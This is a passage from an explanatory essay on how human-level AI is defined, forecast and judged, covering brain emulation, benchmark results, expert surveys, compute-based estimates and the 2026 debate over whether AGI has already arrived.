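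| Human-scale cerebellum (2021) | 68 billion | Statistical rules taken from anatomy | A reflex in which the eyes follow a moving scene | Firing rates fell within the range found in animals |
| Digital Twin Brain (2023) | 86 billion | Scans of living people, in blocks 3 mm across | Ratings of emotional pictures, with a correlation of 0.655 | Brain scans and ratings from the people it modelled |

The Digital Twin Brain has as many neurons as a person and ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It can't hold a conversation or add two numbers. A block of brain tissue 3 millimetres across holds vast numbers of neurons, and no scan of a living person shows which of them connect. The model's makers adjusted it to match the brain scans and trained it to predict the ratings, so its agreement with those data is weak evidence that it works like a brain.

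The New Atlantis made a similar point in 2009 about press reports that an IBM simulation had matched a cat's brain. Programmers could simplify each neuron further and use the computing power they saved to add more neurons, until the same machine became "human-scale". A neuron count therefore partly reflects the computer's power and is very weak evidence of how close the model is to a brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and the cost of scanning facilities to be the most likely obstacles to emulation. Computers have since run simplified models with as many neurons as a human brain, but the data needed to fill in the models' details is missing. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain, even the worm's, at the same time and in enough detail to tell them apart. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to infer what neurons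 do from their structure. They scored existing simulations on ten features, such as learning and the effects of chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and none scored highly on all ten.

### What trained systems did over the same period

Meanwhile, systems that companies trained have reached or passed human standards on many intellectual tasks. Three results show how fast this has happened:

- METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks can't measure longer times reliably.
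- FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent, though on a corrected and slightly smaller set.
- On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent when they came out in March 2026. ARC Prize (September 2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave Astra 62.7 per cent with its standard test setup.

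These are software tasks with clear answers, so doing well on them doesn't show that any system meets a definition covering physical work or every kind of mental work. But people find them difficult, and no brain emulation has attempted anything like them. Developers made these models without scanning a brain, by training artificial networks on text and other data and then training them further with rewards for good answers.

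Comparing a fly's feeding reflex with advanced mathematics may be unfair to emulation, because a partial copy of a brain might be useless for human tasks while a complete one could have every human ability. The lack of human-level results so far is therefore consistent with emulation being on course. A fairer test is how much work remains, and there has been real progress on that. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. A recent preprint also claims that an AI system makes checking mouse neurons 84 times faster.

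Brain emulation still has a very long way to go. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. At $100 per neuron, mapping it would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest human sample scanned in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. Even with a finished map, modellers would still have to work out how to get from the wiring to everything a person does, which they haven't yet managed for the worm.

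Differences in funding and staffing also explain some of the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Those researchers might have got much further with the budget of a large AI company, so we can't conclude from their slower progress that emulation is inherently harder. But "main route" would ordinarily mean the method most people are pursuing or the one producing human-level results, and emulation is neither.

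### The debt to neuroscience

Someone who still thinks copying the brain is the main route could reply that trained systems owe their design to the brain, and the history partly supports this. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons and showed that they could carry out logical operations. In 1951, Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a vacuum-tube machine with a small network of neuron-like units that learned by adjusting their connections in response to rewards. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an influential early learning network, followed in 1957. Today's networks still consist of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength.

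These researchers borrowed a general idea about neurons. They didn't copy the wiring of any particular brain, and from the start their networks lacked most of the biological detail that emulation tries to preserve. Sandberg and Bostrom note that level 3 of their roadmap, which tracks the average activity of groups of neurons, resembles artificial neural network models. But an emulation at that level would still take its connections from a brain, whereas a language model gets its connection strengths from training. The history therefore supports a different claim, that studying brains can give engineers useful ideas.

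Trained systems now also help researchers work towards brain emulation. The fly and mouse connectomes depended on trained networks to trace neurons through millions of images, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect further advances in AI to remove much of the remaining manual work. If they are right, progress in machine learning is likely to bring brain emulation sooner.

### Learning from what people write

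Another defence is that language models do copy people indirectly, by learning their habits and mistakes from text. On this view, training on text is an easier form of emulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could learn to imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one, while a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, and many different internal processes could have produced the same pages. The model is therefore only a simulation of the writer by their definition.

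The reply is right that trained systems depend heavily on human beings, but this doesn't support the claim about brain emulation, because training on text doesn't require a scanner, a connectome or a model of a neuron. A defender could widen "emulation" to include any imitation of human behaviour. The claim would then fit the record much better, but it would no longer be about copying brains. It would also leave out what models learn from rewards and from playing against themselves, as AlphaGo did.

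### Other reasons to emulate a brain

Many people who work on emulation aren't mainly trying to build AI. Sandberg and Bostrom list brain research first among its benefits, and mention copies of particular people as a form of "digital immortality". Zanichelli and colleagues add that emulations could be used to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric conditions. Some people hope that AI with a brain-like design would be easier to align with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could reduce the risks as AI approaches and then passes human ability.

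These goals can justify work on emulation even if trained systems reach human-level AI first. Some also require much more than an ability-based definition does. A doctor who wants to test a drug needs a model that responds to it for the same reasons a brain does, and someone who hopes to survive as a copy needs the copy to have their memories. A trained network could do a person's job excellently without meeting either requirement. This is a good reason to keep studying emulation, but not to expect human-level AI to come from it.

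The physicist who commented on the New Atlantis article, apparently the same Gubrud whose 1997 definition included brain-like complexity, thought IBM's "brute-force approach" was unlikely to be the most efficient way to build practical AI. He expected it to do more for the understanding of natural nervous systems, with some possible benefit to AI later.

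## Using the definition in a forecast

Anyone forecasting human-level AI has to say what must happen as well as when. Forecasters use the same names for different events, and researchers have given dates more than fifty years apart for two events that sound almost alike.

### Every task or every occupation

Those two events come from a series of surveys of AI researchers, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labour" exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.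 Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. In the table, the 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The latest dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

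| Researchers answered in | Machine intelligence, 50% | Full automation of labour, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These dates are in a strange order, because full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents put full automation later, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about labour followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more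 cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

Some respondents may have answered about adoption despite the instruction. That mistake is easy to make. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make it in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where they describe the labour question as requiring economic deployment, although the question explicitly excludes it.

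The format of the question also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents in 2023 gave a year for a stated probability, and the others gave a probability for a stated year. With the same definition of machine intelligence, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight to reach the date of 2047.

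AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations and gets a median of 2073. It also fits and averages the curves differently, so the choice of definition isn't the only reason the date changes. It finds that the press and other writers have reported the earlier, task-based date far more widely than the one for occupations. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the date when researchers expect AI to outperform people should add that the same survey gave 2116 for occupations.

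Researchers gave the newest dates, 2042 and 2098, in December 2024, so the dates can't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. According to Portfolio, about 10 per cent of the people invited responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey sampled from.

A cleaner test of wording is to ask the same people about thresholds that differ only in the percentage of tasks automated. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) did this with people who attended three AI conferences in 2018. The median forecast was an even chance that AI would be able to automate 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent within 50. These forecasters evidently expected the last few tasks to take a long time.

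### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, lists particular tests instead of using phrases such as "every task". In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for the first "general" one.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | A two-hour Turing test with determined questioners, who can send text, images and audio |
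| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to; 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | An average of 90% on a multiple-choice test of many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | 90% on a set of interview-level programming problems |
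| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions |
| Forecast | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Both questions require one unified system, so a company couldn't pass by combining a chess program with a chatbot. The general system also has to handle physical objects and pass a harder conversation test, which plausibly explains the extra four years. But it doesn't have to play the video game, so a system could in principle meet the harder-sounding question's requirements first.

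The SAT condition also limits the system to fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on hundreds of old exams would fail even if it got every question right. The limit is meant to make the exam test mathematics rather than memory. But because it restricts how the system learned, the forecast question doesn't depend only on ability, and an evaluator who has only the finished system can't check whether the limit was met.

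Someone also has to run the tests and announce the results. A company with no interest in a 1980s video game may never test its system on it, so the question could stay open for years after a capable system exists. A forecaster who expects this should give a later date, so the date on Metaculus partly reflects which tests forecasters expect people to run.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

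The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. Its definition of AGI requires AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This corresponds to Morris and colleagues' Expert level in every such occupation.

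The 2050 date also depends on a condition. The experts first gave an 80 per cent median chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave a date on the assumption that this would happen. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.) For an overall chance of 50 per cent, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 per cent, and that happens some years after 2050. A headline that gives 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leaves out the one-in-five chance that it won't come this century.

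The panel's date is 18 years later than the Metaculus date for a "general" system. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. A system could pass all the tests on the Metaculus list and still be a poor lawyer, whereas the institute's definition covers every profession done mainly with the mind, so a single profession that AI can't yet do is enough to delay the date. Only Metaculus requires the system to build something physical, which narrows the gap. The forecasters are also different people, and nobody has asked both groups about both definitions.

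Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. The sample is small. The results seem compatible with the 2050 forecast, because doing "a wide range" of tasks is much less demanding than doing every mental occupation.

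### Disagreement that wording cannot explain

Forecasts can also differ when everyone answers the same question. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 per cent of US adults and 91 per cent of staff at Anthropic expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That gap is too large to come from a few people reading "Nobel-level" differently. Anthropic's staff may know more about how AI will develop, or they may be more optimistic about their own product.

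Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of US workers. The two groups could agree completely about AI and still give different answers, because "their current work" means programming for many people at Anthropic and nursing or driving for many other workers.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, an earlier report from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts answering the same questions. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training who see the same data still reach very different conclusions.

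Wording also can't explain why a forecast date moves when the definition stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey sampled researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found no notable effect from this change. Researchers more likely changed their forecasts because of what they had seen in the meantime, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts on the Metaculus questions have moved even further, from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues.

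This movement is a reason to distrust the exact dates. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. If so, the 2050 date may be too late even for the institute's demanding definition. But good benchmark scores are stronger evidence of the skills tested than of ability in every profession.

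### How much computing the brain does

Some forecasters start from the brain instead of from opinions. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, then work out when computers will be able to do as many. Bostrom did this in the same paper in which he defined superintelligence. He multiplied four rough figures:

10^11 neurons × 5 × 10^3 synapses each × 10^2 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

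He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. The product is in bits per second, so the estimate assumes that a computer needs about one operation per bit. He regarded 10^17 as close to an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer might not need this duplication.

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a lower figure from the retina, which does a job that engineers know how to program. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions per point:

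10 × 10^6 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain comes to 10^14. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful work for its size as the retina. Bostrom thought the cortex was probably less efficient, because evolution has had longer to perfect simple tasks such as detecting edges.

The two figures also rest on different assumptions about what the builders know. At 10^17, they simulate each neuron separately. At 10^14, they have only a thousand operations per second for each neuron, so they have to replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that does the same job. Bostrom pointed out that unless someone can work out the simpler versions without first building a whole brain, engineers will discover how to save the computing only after they have human-level AI.

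### The dates for matching hardware

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speed doubles every d years, the wait for a target speed C is

d × log₂(C / (1.5 × 10^12))

Reaching 10^14 takes about six doublings, or six years if speed doubles every 12 months and nine years if it doubles every 18. Reaching 10^17 takes 16 doublings, or just over 17 using the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17. Bostrom's dates for the higher figure fit the unrounded number.

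| Estimate of the brain | Bostrom's dates for a supercomputer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 2004 to 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it by 2005, at 2.6 × 10^14 |
| 10^17 | 2015 to 2024 | The US machine Summit passed it in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure in 2020 |

The hardware forecast was therefore very good, especially as Bostrom doubted that the trend could be trusted for more than about fifteen years. (His short-term forecast was less accurate. In 2000 he relayed an expectation that IBM's next machine would exceed 10^15 by about 2005, but when he checked, it had reached only about a quarter of that.) But human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware. In October 2005 he noted that computers had passed Moravec's figure and that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI.

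This doesn't refute his argument, because he treated sufficient hardware and suitable software as separate requirements. For the software, he hoped neuroscientists would learn the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years, by 2012, and called this "a wild guess". He expected engineers to need only the brain's methods of learning and its initial structure, not a realistic copy of it. In 2008 he added that he had set out a case for superintelligence by 2033 and would put the probability below 50 per cent. The failure in 2005 does refute anyone who expected human-level AI as soon as hardware matched the brain.

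Bostrom's 2005 note also shows how much the estimate depends on the level of detail. The Blue Brain Project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 operations per second. He wrote that a whole brain at that level would need about 2 × 10^19. But the brain has 10^11 neurons by his own estimate, which is ten million times as many, and

22.8 × 10^12 × 10^7 ≈ 2.3 × 10^20

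is more than ten times his figure. Either way, the estimates run from 10^14 to at least 10^19 for the same organ, and the levels that the emulation roadmap considers most likely extend to 10^25.

He said that if Blue Brain succeeded, it would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing that human intelligence requires. That would follow if a simulated brain showed human abilities. The project's later simulations didn't produce any animal behaviour, so the amount of computing they used doesn't set an upper bound on what intelligence requires.

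### The estimates of 2020 and a criticism

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a standard measure of computer speed, would be enough to do what the brain does. He compared several methods, including counting signals at synapses, scaling up from the retina, and calculating a physical limit from the brain's energy use. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be needed. He assumed the computer would have the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

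His colleague Ajeya Cotra used figures of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) to forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A system could match human abilities without having that effect. Cotra estimated the computation needed for training in several ways. One used the amount a brain does between birth and adulthood, and another used the far larger amount done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which combined the size of a brain-like network with trends in how much training such networks need. Her median date was about 2050.

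Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. The computing an AI system needs depends on which algorithms people know, and it falls as they find better ones. For example, someone who knew only insertion sort would predict a date years too late for hardware that can sort a million numbers, because merge sort needs far fewer comparisons.

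This is a strong objection to reading a date off the brain's computing power, as the events of 2005 had already shown. It is less damaging to Cotra, who spread her estimates over many orders of magnitude and allowed for improving algorithms. Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, had defended the method in *Biological Anchors Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the estimates make it hard to claim that AI needs vastly more computing power than people will soon have. But even a loose bound depends on engineers finding software roughly as efficient as evolution's, and no calculation about the brain can establish that they will.

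In *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. One of her reasons was that she was now using a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI, so some of the change came from the definition. In a 2023 discussion called *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed to forecast the same thing, the ability to automate 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians still differed widely, with Cotra's 13 years away, Kokotajlo's 4 and Erdil's 40.

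### A lifetime of computing

Carlsmith's 10^15 is a rate, while the cost of training a model is a total, and a comparison needs a length of time to connect the two. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s does

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

by that age. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 times as much. The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

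| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Total after 10^9 seconds (FLOP) | GPT-4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 |

GPT-4 had 200 lifetimes of computing by Moravec's estimate and a fifth of a lifetime by Bostrom's higher one. If matching a lifetime's total computing were enough for human ability, GPT-4 would at least equal an adult by Carlsmith's middle figure. But it scored 27 out of 100 on the scale from Hendrycks and colleagues, where 100 represents a well-educated adult.

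A computing total doesn't measure what the computing achieved. A computer could use 10^24 operations to calculate digits of pi and learn nothing. Two systems with the same total can also start from different places. Evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, which the lifetime figure leaves out, whereas a new language model starts with random values. They also learn from different material, since a child sees, touches and moves things while a language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime.

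Comparing rates of computation has the same limits. Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, which matches Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. But an H100 running a poor program would still lack human-level abilities.

Matching the number doesn't make the design brain-like either. Two systems can perform the same number of operations but differ in which operations they perform, in what order, and in how their parts are connected. Engineers trained GPT-4 by repeatedly adjusting its values so that it predicted text better. Nothing in that method refers to the brain, so they would have used the same amount of computing if the brain had needed a thousand times more or less. A brain-like design also need not match the number, since a faithful brain emulation could use far more than 10^15 FLOP/s if it had to track chemical details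 that don't affect performance.

### Writing a forecast that others can check

A forecaster can avoid most of these confusions by writing down three things separately:

1. The definition, including the people, the tasks, the share of tasks the system must pass, and any limit on cost, time or tools.
2. The evidence that will settle whether the system meets it, including who will do the testing and what happens if nobody does.
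3. Any assumption about how engineers will build it.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* is a good model for the first of these. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. It then gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. Readers interested in technology can use the first forecast, but those interested in employment need both. The definition doesn't specify how to test whether a system is "intelligent enough" for a job it isn't doing.

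The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, also gives separate dates for separate events. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI good enough at coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the narrow definition years before the broad one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November 2026, whose title puts the "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The intelligence explosion is a third event, so that date is not a forecast for either of the other two.

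Suppose a government department wants to know when AI could do most office work. Its definition might require a single system to match the median qualified worker in 90 per cent of the jobs on a published list of computer-based jobs. The system would have the same tools and deadlines as the worker and could cost no more than the worker's wage. To settle the question, an independent body could give the system and a sample of paid workers the same fifty assignments from each job, and have graders mark the results without knowing who produced them. If nobody has run the test by the closing date, the department should record the question as unresolved, not as a "no".

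The assumption about method then goes into the probability. Let A be the event that a system passes by 2035, and R the assumption that current training methods are enough without a fundamental discovery. Then

P(A) = P(A | R) × P(R) + P(A | not R) × P(not R)

As an invented example, suppose the department thinks R is 60 per cent likely, and gives A a 70 per cent chance if R is true and a 20 per cent chance if R is false. The forecast is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 50 per cent. A critic who agrees with everything else but thinks R is only 30 per cent likely gets 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 35 per cent. Both can see that they disagree about the method, not about what counts as success.

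Researchers disagree about whether current methods are enough to reach AGI. In the Cybernews survey, as Playtech reports, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would need a fundamental discovery, 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough, and 26.2 per cent thought they might be. The belief that AI will arrive when computers match the brain, or when engineers can copy one, belongs in the same place in the forecast, with its own probability.

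The department can also name signs that would make it revise P(A) before the test takes place. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Neither would meet the department's definition.

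## Judging whether a system meets the definition

Several people have declared that AGI is already here. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that current AI has human-level intelligence. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived. Some critics dispute what the systems can do, and others dispute what the terms mean. Checking a system against a definition one clause at a time makes it easier to tell which kind of disagreement is involved.

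### Going through the clauses

1. Copy the definition's exact words and split them into clauses that could be true or false separately.
2. Name the system exactly, including its version, its settings and any software it works with.
3. Look for evidence about each clause, and note who produced it and when.
4. Check which people the testers compared the system with, and whether both sides worked under the same conditions.
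5. Mark each clause "met", "not met" or "unknown". If nobody has tested a clause, it is unknown.
6. Combine the marks in the way the definition requires.

If a definition requires every clause, "met" can count as 1, "unknown" as ½ and "not met" as 0. The verdict is then the lowest mark:

verdict = min(v_1, v_2, …, v_n)

A system that fails any clause does not meet the definition, even if it meets all the others. If it has failed none but the result for at least one is unknown, the verdict is unknown.

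Other definitions require a system to pass some number r of the tasks on a list. If it has passed k tasks and u remain untested, it meets the definition when k ≥ r and fails when k + u < r. Otherwise the verdict is open. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* uses a rule of this kind for a bet between Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI and expects rapid progress. They are betting on whether AI will be able to do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027. Suppose a system has done five of the tasks, failed two and not attempted three. The verdict is open because it could still reach eight, but one more failure would make that impossible.

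### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from an informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They require both breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those fields). They rely on clear cases, since they don't think there is a sharp threshold. For example, people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

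Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the article, describes its evidence as a series of increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think leading models have reached the first two. As evidence for the lowest tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual people.

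Chen and colleagues argue that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, thinking as people do or surpassing them. It doesn't need a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. It doesn't have to set its own goals either, and they compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as answering accurately but only when asked. They also argue that slow learning doesn't count against a system, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

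These exclusions follow from their view that "intelligence is a functional property that can be realized in different substrates", which Feser (2026) quotes and criticises in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. Their definition is therefore based on abilities, so the procedure applies to it.

The evidence is strong that models have depth in several fields, but weaker that they can do "almost all" tasks. Chen and colleagues don't list the tasks or say what share of them would be enough. Many of their examples are problems that a model can finish in a single session, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the scale from Hendrycks and colleagues. "A human" could also mean either an individual or people in general. No individual can do almost everything that people in general can do, so a model might match any one person's range and still fall far short of humanity's.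 Chen told Johnson that models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans possess" it, which suggests that the comparison is with an individual, the easier standard to meet.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Daniel Story objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it an "anthropocentric bias" when critics want to require cognitive tasks that involve movement. The objection is fair. Chen and colleagues could fix the definition by restricting it to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but they would then be making a narrower claim.

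### Whether a list of abilities can define intelligence

The philosopher Feser objects to the definition itself. He thinks it is circular, because people often use "cognitive tasks" to mean tasks that require intelligence. He also thinks it is too broad, because defining intelligence by performance doesn't let us tell intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal doesn't let a miner tell gold from pyrite.

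His main complaint is that the definition lists the effects of intelligence and leaves out what intelligence is. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition. In the same way, he argues, people can do mathematics and science because they can form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another, and these capacities are the essence of intelligence.

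The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because a list of tasks explains what "cognitive" means without mentioning intelligence. The comparison with gold is a more serious objection, because Chen and colleagues conclude that models *are* intelligent, and that conclusion requires the premise that intelligence is a functional property. Feser points out that stating this premise doesn't prove it.

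Like Searle's Chinese Room, the objection doesn't affect the claim that a model can do almost all cognitive tasks. Feser imagines someone arguing that a stone is intelligent because intelligent systems needn't share human architecture. A definition based on the ability to do cognitive tasks excludes the stone because the stone can't do any of them.

Feser says we already know that AI isn't intelligent, because its designers build it to simulate intelligence, just as stage magicians use ordinary methods to simulate magic. A reader of his blog asked whether this implies that there is anything computers will never be able to do. Without such a prediction, his argument can't affect whether a system meets any clause of the definition about ability.

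In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers built language models to predict text, and he thinks that mechanism is enough to explain what they do. To establish AGI, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. This condition is very hard for any machine to meet, since a computer's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text also tells us little about how it works. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to trace Claude's internal activity to find out how it adds two numbers.

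In the *Daily Nous* discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a point more useful to a judge. After bringing up the lookup table, he argues that it matters whether an answer came from an unaided person. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but a glance would not be enough if the shopper knew that skilled people had been making imitation fruit and might have put some on the shelves. Maudlin uses this against inferring intelligence from behaviour, but it also applies to judging ability. A short quiz reveals less about a model's knowledge than about a person's, so an evaluator has to test more of a model's skills directly.

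### Evidence against the claim

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake test scores for general ability. They cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The two groups often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement. The models gave confident answers even when the researchers had marked the evidence as uncertain.

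Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as proof that similar answers can come from very different processes. An ability-based definition allows for different processes, but the misplaced confidence matters because it appears in the answers themselves. Recognising when the evidence is too weak for a firm judgement is a cognitive task, and people did it better on this test.

In reported medical tests, models stayed accurate without important information but became unstable after small changes to the questions. A model that gets a question right without the facts needed to answer it is probably exploiting clues in the test, so its score overstates its medical skill.

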